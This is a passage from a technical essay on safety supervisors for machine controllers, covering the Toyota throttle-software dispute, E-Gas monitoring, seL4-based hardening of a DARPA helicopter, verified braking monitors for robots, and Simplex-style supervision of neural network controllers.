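The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA for help in March 2010, after years of complaints that Toyotas accelerated on their own. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) summarizes both agencies' findings. NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings and no software flaw that would produce unintended acceleration. Electromagnetic interference well above the certification limits did not open the throttle. NASA did find that two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration under very specific conditions, but it found no evidence that this had happened in the real world.

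NHTSA attributed the complaints to other causes. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals stuck, defects for which Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles. Most complaints described cars that shot forward from a standstill or a very low speed. Where drivers also reported that the brakes didn't work, NHTSA thought they had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. Event recorders in the vehicles it inspected from incidents in 2010 supported this. They indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked at the last second or not at all, except in one case where something had trapped the pedal. NHTSA blamed floor mats for the rare long runaways at high speed.

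The agency also found that the brakes could overcome even a wide-open throttle. But pumping them repeatedly can deplete the vacuum that assists the driver's foot. Koopman cites NHTSA measurements in which holding a car against a wide-open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force once the vacuum was depleted, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with the vacuum intact.

Barr maintained after the verdict that NASA had never ruled out the software as a cause and had only failed to find the specific defect, in remarks reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). NASA had also worked to a tight schedule, with wrong information about the memory and the stack. However, it had looked for a realistic way for a fault to lead to an open throttle. Correcting the two errors makes such a failure easier to produce, but doesn't show that it happened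 in any car.

NHTSA's methods set another limit. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* explains that the agency's defect investigators look for demonstrable hazards with substantial numbers of failures, and do not try to explore every way electronics could fail. For decades, they had attributed many incidents to pedal mistakes partly because they found no physical damage. The absence of damage is weak evidence against a software fault, because a flipped bit disappears when the driver restarts the car, whereas a trapped pedal or a frayed cable can leave traces. Data from the event recorders are stronger evidence because they show what the drivers were doing.

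### What the two sides dispute about the crash

A Toyota spokeswoman quoted by Claims Journal (2013) said there were "no real-world scenarios" in which its electronics could cause unintended acceleration. Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. Barr told the jury that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. The jury agreed that the software was to blame and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

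Software engineer David Cummings (2017) argues in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* that the jury got it wrong. He had published his full argument in a peer-reviewed article in December 2016. In that article, he accepts Barr's description of the design for the sake of argument and asks where Bookout's foot could have been when Task X stopped running.

If she was pressing the accelerator, the throttle would have stuck open. But she would then have moved her foot to the brake to stop the car. The brake echo check would have detected the change and closed the throttle about 200 ms later, and ordinary braking would have stopped the car.

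If she was already braking when Task X stopped, she must have lifted her foot off the accelerator first. Task X ran many times a second, so it would have set the throttle to idle before her foot reached the brake, and the throttle would have stayed at idle after the task stopped. The same holds if her foot was on neither pedal, except in the few milliseconds after she released the accelerator. If the task stopped then, the throttle could have stuck open, but pressing the brake would have triggered the check.

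Cummings adds that the facts of the crash fit a closed throttle. Bookout said she had braked to slow down for the exit, and Barr placed the start of the incident on the ramp. The test at 90 miles per hour used cruise control, which was off in Bookout's car. In the test at 45, the driver pressed both pedals, a mistake that Barr's theory assumed Bookout had not made.

Barr answered that the brake echo check was not fully reliable, but he gave no specific reason on the stand, and the check had worked in the tests he discussed. He also suggested a second memory error, comparing memory corruption to a ricocheting bullet that damages several places at once. If a fault killed Task X and also overwrote the throttle command with a large value while Bookout was braking, the throttle would have opened and the check would not have acted until she released the pedal. Many drivers who pump the brakes never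 release them completely.

No layer of the Camry's supervisor would catch that sequence. Cummings objects that it requires damage to two particular places in memory, and that Barr identified neither a bug that would cause it nor any sign that it had happened. The objection seems right about the crash. The sequence was possible, but the trial evidence is not enough to calculate whether it was more likely than a pedal mistake. The skid marks, which one of the plaintiffs' lawyers considered important to the verdict, show that Bookout was braking at that point. They do not directly show whether the throttle was open, and the plaintiffs relied on an expert's estimate that the car would have stopped sooner with the throttle closed.

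The experts also disagree about how often such faults occur. Koopman assumed one hardware fault per chip every 100,000 hours and that 2% of faults are dangerous, or 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. About 430,000 Camrys a year, each driven an hour a day, add up to 157 million hours annually, which gives 31 dangerous faults a year, or one every 11.6 days. Cummings calls the use of this research highly questionable. The estimate uses general failure rates rather than Toyota's, and a dangerous fault does not necessarily open the throttle. Still, it shows why a carmaker with hundreds of thousands of identical computers on the road cannot dismiss a fault as too rare to matter.

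Arguments about code quality matter less, because untidy code is not evidence that a particular task stopped running on a particular ramp. Koopman told the jury that Toyota's roughly 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, were a sign of bad software. Cummings counted 68 in 8,552 lines of Koopman's own research code, which scales up to nearly 8,000 in a program of Toyota's size. A university research tool does not have to be as safe as a throttle, but the comparison weakens the claim that such a count proves a program unsafe.

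All of the experts had a stake in the matter. The plaintiffs hired Barr and Koopman, and several carmakers hired Cummings's company after he reviewed the trial. Cummings had not seen the source code either.

Little of the dispute concerns the basic design. Barr lists his findings on the watchdog and the fail-safe modes among those that Toyota's expert did not rebut. Cummings's case depends on the brake echo check rather than on the watchdog. Toyota's expert argued that the fail-safe layers, taken together, would catch any realistic fault. Even if the jury was wrong about the crash, a reader can still conclude that the watchdog would have missed a dead Task X.

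### The E-Gas concept and the same dead task

Carmakers already had another way to supervise an electronic throttle, the E-Gas monitoring concept, which a working group in the German car industry had developed in the 1990s. It divides the software into three levels.

Level 1 is the code that turns the pedal position into a throttle command. Level 2 is separate code, usually on the same processor, that checks the result. It reads the pedal again, calculates the most torque (turning force) the driver could be asking for, and compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing. A Korean guide to the concept, *E GAS Monitoring Concept 의 ISO 26262 Part 3 Concept Part 까지*, quotes the requirement that the engine computer detect unintended acceleration and switch to a safe state.

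At Level 3, a separate monitoring chip acts as a question-and-answer watchdog, and each step of Level 2 contributes to the answer. If the answers are wrong or late too often, the chip shuts off the throttle motor through its own circuit.

Suppose Task X dies as before, with the throttle command at 50%. As long as the driver wants about that much power, Level 2 finds no discrepancy, and the car still does what the driver wants. When the driver lifts off the pedal, the permitted torque drops to almost nothing while the engine keeps pulling. If Level 2 waits half a second to rule out a brief disturbance and then cuts the fuel, a car moving at 20 meters per second will have traveled 10 meters by then, and the driver will not have had to touch the brake.

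Suppose instead that Level 2 ran inside Task X, as Toyota's fail-safes did, and stopped when Task X died. The answers to the monitoring chip would be wrong because they would lack Level 2's part. If the chip sent a question every 80 ms and allowed five wrong answers in a row, it would shut off the throttle motor after about 0.4 seconds. It would do this even if the driver had noticed nothing, because a processor that can no longer check itself is faulty. The drawback is that a failure in the checking code alone can make a car that was driving normally lose power.

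The biggest difference from the brake echo check is the driver's role. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists the principle that monitoring should be as independent as possible of how the driver reacts. Barr's proposal for the Camry only partly meets this principle. He wanted the monitor chip to reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This would have needed no new hardware, and the reset would have restarted Task X with only a brief drop in engine speed. It would also have worked if the driver's foot was already on the brake, but it would still have depended on the driver braking.

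Toyota later added a brake override, which gives the brake priority over the accelerator. NHTSA reports that NASA considered such a system a broad defense against unintended engine power. However, Koopman says that the override in the 2010 Camry ran in Task X. It could help with a pedal trapped under a floor mat, but if Task X failed, the override would stop working along with the throttle control.

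E-Gas also misses some faults. If a shared input circuit delivers the same wrong pedal reading to both levels, Level 2 accepts the torque that Level 1 produces. The tolerance is also a compromise, because cruise control, a cold engine and the air conditioning can all legitimately demand torque, and Level 2 has to allow for each of them to avoid false trips.

The concept works well for a throttle because a short calculation can determine what the driver is requesting with the pedal. IAV's *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* describes a three-level design for driverless cars, based on E-Gas, with a monitoring level above the function it checks. It is still easy to compare a steering command with the steering angle. But when a neural network generates the command, no short calculation can determine what the command should have been, so a car that precisely carries out a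 bad command passes the check.

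## Safety code proved correct on a helicopter and a ground robot

A supervisor only has to check that the machine could still reach a safe state after carrying out a neural network's command, which doesn't require working out the best command. For a robot approaching a wall, this check is a single inequality.

### Why the code has to be small and separate

Exhaustive testing is practical only for code with very few inputs. A check on a small robot might take two inputs, the distance to the nearest obstacle (up to 75 centimeters in steps of a thousandth of a millimeter) and the requested speed (up to 250 millimeters per second in steps of one). A computer that tries a million combinations a second can test all 188 million or so in just over three minutes. Adding a third input with a million possible values would lengthen the test to about six years.

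A formal proof covers all inputs at once, so the effort it takes depends on how much code there is and how many ways the parts can affect each other. Teams have formally verified operating-system code of about ten thousand lines, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions.

Monitor code has to be separate as well as small, because a proof about a few hundred lines of it assumes that no other program changes its memory. Nothing ensured this on the Camry, where an overflowing stack could overwrite the operating system's task table. The program that keeps the others separate is therefore a good one to prove correct first.

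### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system cut down to a few jobs. It divides memory among programs, switches the processor between them and passes their messages. Device drivers and networking, which Linux includes in its kernel, run on seL4 as ordinary programs.

The developers of the seL4 kernel describe its proof in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The central theorem is that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C behave only in ways its mathematical specification predicts. Further theorems concern permissions. A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability, a token that names the resource and lists what the holder may do with it. If program A has only the right to send messages to program B, it can change only its own data, B's message buffer and B's scheduling state, whatever code it runs. A also can't gain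 more rights than the designers' access policy allows.

On the Camry, this would have stopped one program's overflow from reaching the task table, but not radiation from flipping a bit there, because the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. For one processor family, ARMv7, a compiler error cannot undermine the proof, because the developers extended it to the machine code.

The proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets does not cover what a program could infer from how long operations take. For a supervisor, getting processor time when it needs it matters more than secrecy, and a proof about which programs may change which data does not guarantee that time. The developers calculated upper limits on how long the kernel's own operations take. Designers can use these limits to plan a schedule, but they still have to give the supervisor a high enough priority.

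The kernel also enforces whatever permissions it receives at startup, including mistaken ones. A system the size of a drone's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand. A tool called CAmkES generates them from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that they match the description. The developers also proved a precise model of the startup procedure correct, but not its actual code.

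Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the project that brought seL4 to a helicopter at US$18 million over four and a half years, shared among five organizations. The kernel's first correctness proof dates from 2009, so that figure doesn't include its cost. Later users don't have to pay for the proof again, and by the developers' own assessment, building a high-assurance system on seL4 now costs less than traditional testing. This assessment applies to systems whose safety follows mainly from keeping the parts separate.

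### An attack on a helicopter in flight

The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly with or without a pilot. One computer flies it, and a second, the mission computer, handles the camera and the radio link to the ground and sends commands to the first. DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose the helicopter for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. In 2013 DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers to test the original version. The team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

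Boeing's own engineers did most of the rework. They first moved all of the mission computer's software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no protection by itself, because everything still shared one compartment. They then split the software into several compartments with narrow channels between them. Finally, they used a programming language that rules out many memory errors to rewrite the parts that communicate with the ground, check encrypted commands and manage the mission. They left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine and expected it to have security holes.

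In February 2017 the helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, and the red team attacked it in flight. The attackers had all the source code and documentation. They also started with full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. A second attack came from an infected USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. From the camera's virtual machine, they could at most send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received.

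In 2021 DARPA also let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack a small drone with the same protection, and seL4's website reports that they all failed. Such tests can reveal mistaken assumptions, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers did not break in during the time they had.

People involved in the program differ on how much researchers proved about the helicopter as a whole. Kathleen Fisher, who started the program, reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved several system-wide security properties, including memory safety and protection against unauthenticated messages. But the seL4 developers write that the link between their theorems and the overall security analysis remained informal. They also excluded radio jamming from a related analysis of the drone.

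Confinement worked on Little Bird because the camera software did not need to control the helicopter. A neural network that steers must be able to send steering commands, and seL4 would deliver even a disastrous one. Catching such a command requires a proof about how the vehicle moves.

### Deriving a braking rule

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduces such a proof with a water tank. A controller sets the inflow and cannot change it again for up to ε seconds. If the tank has room for 3 liters and ε is 5 seconds, any inflow up to 0.6 liters per second is safe, because at worst the tank is exactly full when the controller next acts. The rule for a robot driving toward a wall must also include a braking distance, because the robot, unlike the inflow, cannot stop at once.

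Suppose the robot is moving at speed $v$, can accelerate at up to $A$ and brakes at $b$. Its monitor runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Before the monitor lets the robot accelerate, it has to assume that the robot will do so at full power until the next check. In that time the robot covers

$$\varepsilon v + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2$$

and reaches a speed of $v + A\varepsilon$. Braking from there takes a further

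$$\frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives the smallest distance $d$ to the obstacle at which accelerating is still safe:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right)$$

For a robot that moves at 1 meter per second, brakes at 2 meters per second squared, accelerates at 1 meter per second squared and runs its monitor every 0.1 seconds, the first term is 0.25 meters. The second is 1.5 times 0.105, or about 0.16 meters, so the robot needs about 0.41 meters to the wall before it can accelerate. If it accelerates from that distance, at the next check it is 0.30 meters from the wall and moving at 1.1 meters per second. Accelerating again would require 0.47 meters, so the monitor makes it brake. Braking takes the remaining 0.30 meters and the robot stops as it touches the wall, so a real robot needs an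 extra margin.

The rule also lets the robot keep accelerating at closer range when the monitor checks more often. With a check every 10 ms, the robot may accelerate until it is about 27 centimeters away. With a check every 270 ms, the slowest response time estimated earlier for the T-shirt robot's network, it would have to stop accelerating at 71 centimeters.

To account for moving obstacles, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot is braking. If a person walks toward the robot in the example at 1 meter per second, the person covers up to 65 centimeters before the robot stops, and the required distance grows to about 1.06 meters. The theorem guarantees only that the robot will not be moving when they touch, so the person can still walk into it. A stricter version of the rule also leaves the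 obstacle enough room to stop.

### Carrying the proof down to machine code

A program can misapply a correct rule. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that ModelPlex's formulas are correct but use real numbers, which no processor can store exactly. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap with a chain of tools that turns a proved model of a machine into a program whose machine code is also proved correct.

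The ground robot was slow enough for its safety rule to treat stops as instantaneous, which made the rule much simpler than the braking condition. The robot may drive if the distance to the obstacle is at least its top speed times the cycle time. With a top speed of 25 centimeters per second and a cycle time of 220 ms, that distance is 5.5 centimeters.

The engineer writes a model consisting of the rule and the equations of motion, then proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the robot never drives through the obstacle. VeriPhy derives two monitors from the model and its proof. The first checks each command against the rule. If a command breaks the rule, a fallback controller with its own proof overrides it, in this case by stopping the robot. The second monitor compares the next sensor readings with what the equations allow, so it can detect when the world behaves differently from the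 model, for example when the distance to the obstacle shrinks too fast. The primary controller needs no proof and can be a neural network.

VeriPhy handles real numbers by storing a lower and an upper limit for each quantity as 32-bit integers. Suppose the robot needs 5.5 centimeters, and the computed limits put the distance between 5.4 and 5.6. The command may be unsafe, so the program stops the robot. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the safety result carries over from each step to the next, and a separate program rechecked the robot's motion proof in 6.5 seconds.

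The result relies without proof on about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers, on a hand-written parser and on tools that solve arithmetic problems. It also assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work and that the primary controller cannot overwrite the monitors' memory. seL4 provides this kind of isolation.

The proof also holds if the monitor program runs out of memory and exits. The monitor cannot brake the robot after it exits, so a verified monitor still needs a watchdog timer in separate hardware.

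### The robot experiments, and conditions outside the model

Bohrer and colleagues tried the program on a GoPiGo3, a small two-motor robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimeters from an obstacle and drove straight at it at 10 to 25 centimeters per second. With a correct controller, the robot stopped without the monitor intervening. A faulty controller accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected its command about 4.6 centimeters from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimeters from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position.

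The model assumed that obstacles stand still, so an obstacle driving at the robot violated this assumption. The second monitor detected the violation and triggered an emergency stop. The real robot stopped before it reached the obstacle, but the proof no longer applied and so did not guarantee this. The team also simulated hostile obstacles and large sensor errors, but the paper is inconsistent about the results. Its text reports that emergency stops kept the robot safe, while the caption to a graph of the same runs mentions collisions caused by the environment.

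Distance readings that are too long are probably more dangerous than readings that are too short, but the second monitor in the published formula sets only a lower limit on the new reading. If the laser misses the obstacle and shows an empty corridor, the reading passes, and the first monitor lets the robot drive on. This fault is realistic, because the sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time. The proof assumes correct readings, so it does not cover this case.

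Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if the real machine does not fit the model. Their fallback is safe only when there is a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model.

For example, suppose the floor is wet and the robot in the earlier braking example can slow at only 1 meter per second squared instead of 2. When the monitor orders it to brake, it is 30 centimeters from the wall at 1.1 meters per second and needs 60 centimeters to stop, so it hits the wall at nearly 0.8 meters per second. The monitor could detect within a cycle or so that the robot is slowing too gently, but the robot would already be braking as hard as it could. The engineer could avoid the crash by assuming the weaker braking from the start. This adds about 30 centimeters to the required distance, and the robot would then brake earlier than necessary on a dry floor.

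Later work narrowed some of these gaps. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues replaced their first robot, which they considered far too simple, with one that accelerates gradually and follows curved paths between waypoints. They tested it in simulation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same combination of proof and monitor to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

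### What a safety certificate requires

Safety standards generally do not require the software in a certified safety controller to be proved correct. IEC 61508 lists software development techniques and grades each one for each SIL, for example as "recommended" or "highly recommended". The lecture slides *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, which cover an early draft of the standard, list formal proof as highly recommended for SIL 4, the top level. The industrial robots discussed earlier need only SIL 2.

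The term "formal methods" is also loose. A company that draws its design as a diagram and generates the C code with a commercial tool could argue that it has used a formal method, even if nobody has proved anything about the code. IEC (2024), which publishes the standard, acknowledges in a supplement that software developed with the recommended techniques can still fail while running. The supplement describes mathematical techniques that can rule out many of these failures, and presents them as a way to increase confidence in the software.

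Assessors mostly look for evidence of an orderly process. A checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, starts with general evidence of conformance, followed by items such as a software development plan. The process can still miss basic errors. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) found that the 2010 edition does not require anyone to check whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent, although most errors in critical systems arise in those requirements.

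Similarly, the 2018 edition of the car standard ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of individual pieces of software at ASIL C and D, its two highest safety levels, but does not require it at any level.

Redundant hardware, review and testing can address problems that a software proof cannot. If a relay welds shut, a second hardware channel can still cut the power. Reviewers may find that the specification itself is wrong. Testing checks the real sensors and motors, whose behavior a proof only assumes.

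But testing cannot replace the other methods either. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the limit for SIL 2, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours without such a failure. That would take one machine 340 years, or a thousand machines four months, and engineers might have to start again after any change to the software. Proof is most valuable for faults that are both rare and repeatable, such as a stack that overflows only under an unusual combination of inputs.

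The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the software part closed on November 13, 2026. According to IEC (2026), the new edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods, refers to the 2024 supplement and adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. The list of changes does not include a general requirement to prove software correct. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated has chapters on module tests, integration tests and verification. It also has an annex on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other's memory and timing, the problem seL4 addresses with a proof.

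### Generating monitors for NASA's drones

Few teams could repeat what Bohrer and colleagues did, so tools that generate trustworthy monitors automatically matter more in practice. NASA has developed one such tool, Copilot, since 2008 with the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace. An engineer writes a short specification of the condition to watch, and Copilot translates it into C. NASA's Langley Research Center uses it to monitor drone test flights. Version 4.2 came out in January 2025, and Copilot's package page has since listed version 4.6.

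The generated code always uses the same amount of memory and time, so designers can fit it into a fixed control cycle. The monitor only detects violations. According to NASA slides on the tool, engineers have to write a separate handler that steers the machine to a safe state.

*Runtime Verification with Copilot and Ogma* warns that a fault or delay in the monitoring software could itself affect other subsystems and threaten the whole mission. Ogma, a second NASA tool, translates higher-level requirements into Copilot specifications, so engineers have less to write by hand.

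*Trustworthy runtime verification* (2023) separates two checks that a Copilot monitor needs. One is whether the compiled code does what the specification says, which a proof can establish. The other is whether the specification expresses what the engineers intended. A sample program on Copilot's website reads a temperature as a single byte, turns a heater on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. A tester could quickly try all 256 possible values of the byte, but if the engineer had typed 81 instead of 18 in the specification, the code could still match it for every value.

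## A neural network controller supervised from a separate partition

The GoPiGo3 robot combined an unproven controller with a monitor and a fallback controller that had a proof. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this combination, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Engineers now use it to supervise neural networks, but Sha originally wanted to change the software of a running factory without stopping it.

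### Lui Sha's answer to risky upgrades

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a better production process that needed only a minor software change. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the technician who wrote the software had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down.

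Adding redundant computers does not solve this problem. If three computers vote on every command and engineers upgrade only one, the other two outvote it, so even an excellent upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, its faulty commands win the vote. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

They solved this by monitoring the machine instead of comparing commands, since two controllers can issue different commands and both keep a machine safe. In the Simplex architecture, the new controller runs the machine while a trusted safety unit watches the machine and takes over if it gets too close to danger. The new controller can reach the machine only through the safety unit. The safety unit can also run at a higher priority, so that a runaway program cannot use up its processor time.

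To demonstrate the idea, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job.

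Unlike a sorted list, a motor command often has no correct answer to check it against. Sha's supervisor therefore rejects a command only if it might make the machine unstable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight control software written for that airplane and a simpler backup derived from the Boeing 747. The 747's control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The complex software should keep the airplane within the conditions that the backup can handle.

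Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite those faults. None of these concerns how the complex software works, so that software can be a neural network.

### Two partitions on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines in which a neural network controller is supervised from a separate partition. Neural networks usually run under Linux with large software libraries, which give attackers many ways in and have unpredictable response times. A second computer would isolate the supervisor from these problems, but would add weight, cost and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues instead divided one chip into two partitions with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly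 on the hardware and gives each operating system its own processor cores, memory and devices.

seL4 did the same job on the Little Bird helicopter. The hypervisor here was a commercial product called CLARE, and the paper offers no comparable proof of its isolation. Three of its seven authors are affiliated with the company behind CLARE. To keep one partition from slowing the other, CLARE also divides up the cache, the chip's fast temporary memory, and reserves part of the memory bandwidth for each.

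The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm. A motor swings the arm to keep the pole upright. The neural network ran under Linux on three cores. The fourth core ran a small real-time operating system with the monitor, the fallback controller and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motor. The Linux partition had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. It received measurements and returned proposed commands by message, so an attacker who took over Linux could only propose commands.

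The network had only 769 parameters, and Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation. They acknowledge that balancing a pendulum doesn't require a neural network, but they chose the task because the pendulum moves fast, which makes it a good test of timing.

### The recoverable region

The fallback controller multiplies each of four measured errors by a fixed number and adds up the results. The errors are in the angles of the arm and the pole and in the speeds at which the two angles are changing. A controller this simple can save the pole from some states but not from others. The states from which it can bring the pole back upright form its recoverable region. Nobody can write down the exact shape of this region, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it from the inside with an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional equivalent of an oval:

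$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

Here $x$ is the list of four errors and $P$ is a table of fixed weights. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is upright and still and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor leaves the network in control while the index is below 1 and switches to the fallback controller when it reaches 1.

A version with two errors shows how the index works. Suppose the fallback controller can save a motionless pole that leans by up to 10 degrees, or an upright pole that is moving at up to 50 degrees per second. The index is then

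$$\left(\frac{\text{angle}}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{speed}}{50}\right)^2$$

At 6 degrees and 30 degrees per second, the index is 0.72 and the network stays in control. At 8 degrees and 40 degrees per second, it is 1.28 and the fallback controller takes over, although neither value alone exceeds its limit. The full table of weights can also account for direction, because a leaning pole that is falling further is more likely to fall over than one that is swinging back.

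Control returns to the network only when the index drops below 0.1. If the return threshold were also 1, control could flip rapidly between the two controllers when the pole was near the edge. Because the index grows with the square of the errors, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance from the center to the edge. In the two-error example, a motionless pole would have to be within 3.2 degrees of upright. Nesti and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment. In one test, a strong push left the pole drifting toward instability under the network's control. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

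### A watchdog made of messages

The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. Besides calculating the index, the monitor checks whether the network has sent a fresh message. If not, Linux has missed its deadline and the fallback controller takes over.

This check works as a watchdog timer that uses the network's own output as its signal, so unlike the Camry's watchdog signal, this one stops when the network hangs. The check does not enforce a minimum time between messages, which a windowed watchdog would, and it would not detect a faulty program that sent the same old command in new messages. The instability index would eventually reveal that fault through its effect on the pole.

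Nesti and colleagues timed each step over 10,000 samples. The table gives the results in microseconds (µs), or thousandths of a millisecond.

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Calculating the instability index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Deciding which controller is in charge | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Reading the network's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Full round trip through Linux and the network | 289 | 3,976 |

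The supervisor's work takes a few microseconds. The round trip through Linux takes up to 3.98 ms, which leaves only 24 µs (0.6%) of the 4 ms period. If each of the 10,000 samples was one control cycle, the test covered 40 seconds of balancing. No answer was late, but assuming that delays are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in about 3,300 answers is late. At 250 cycles a second, that would still allow a late answer every 13 seconds on average.

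If the network's output were late, the fallback controller would take over and keep the pole from falling. But this would be a false trip, and frequent false trips would defeat the purpose of having the network. A larger network could not meet this deadline on the same cores. The one on the T-shirt-folding robot needed 62 ms per output on a much more powerful computer.

### What the pendulum experiment leaves open

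The monitor checks only the pole's current state, so if the index is just below 1, an extreme command could push the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, so a pole that had just left the ellipsoid could probably still be saved. The problem never occurred in their tests. The braking condition for the ground robot covers this case by assuming full acceleration until the next check. A designer could similarly shrink the ellipsoid by the farthest the pole could move in one cycle, which would add no computation at run time.

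Nesti and colleagues also tested the ellipsoid by sampling rather than proving it correct. In simulation, they started the fallback controller from a grid of points on the ellipsoid's surface and varied the model's physical parameters by 5%. The controller recovered in every test. They did not test the points in between, and a real pendulum can differ from the model by more than 5% or in ways the model leaves out. They acknowledge that the sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

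Both partitions share a chip, a power supply and a hypervisor, so a common-cause failure could stop the network and the fallback controller together. How much this matters depends on the machine. A robot arm whose brakes close when it loses power would still reach a safe state, but the pole would fall.

### The rover

The second machine was a small rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 meters long with two turns. Calculating a recoverable region for a corridor with unknown obstacles is hard, so the monitor used distances instead. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, scanned the surroundings ten times a second. The safe partition reduced each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

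The monitor used these distances to define three zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 meters per second in the outermost zone and 1 meter per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. Nesti and colleagues set the distances by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor and the braking distance was hard to calculate.

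To test the zones, they made the rover drive toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 meters per second, at which it covers 30 centimeters between scans. The monitor slowed it in steps, and it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan. In a simulated attack, an outside program doubled the speeds the network commanded. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never trained at that speed. The monitor slowed it whenever it got too close to a wall, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. The paper plots only one run each for the box and the attack, which shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

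The side zones are the weakest part of the design. Because the corridor was only about two meters wide, side zones large enough for high speeds would have caused many false trips. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller, reasoning that the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 meter per second, which is slow enough to avoid a collision. But this makes the protection at the sides depend on a speed limit inside the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover got through the test, but the argument for its side zones no longer applied.

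The rover's supervisor was also much more complex than the pendulum's. To use ready-made drivers for the lidar and motors, the safe partition ran a stripped-down Linux and the robot software framework ROS 2, which needed two cores. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The partition had no internet connection, which protected it from remote attack, but a supervisor that includes Linux is far too large to prove correct.

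### When safety stops depending on the AI

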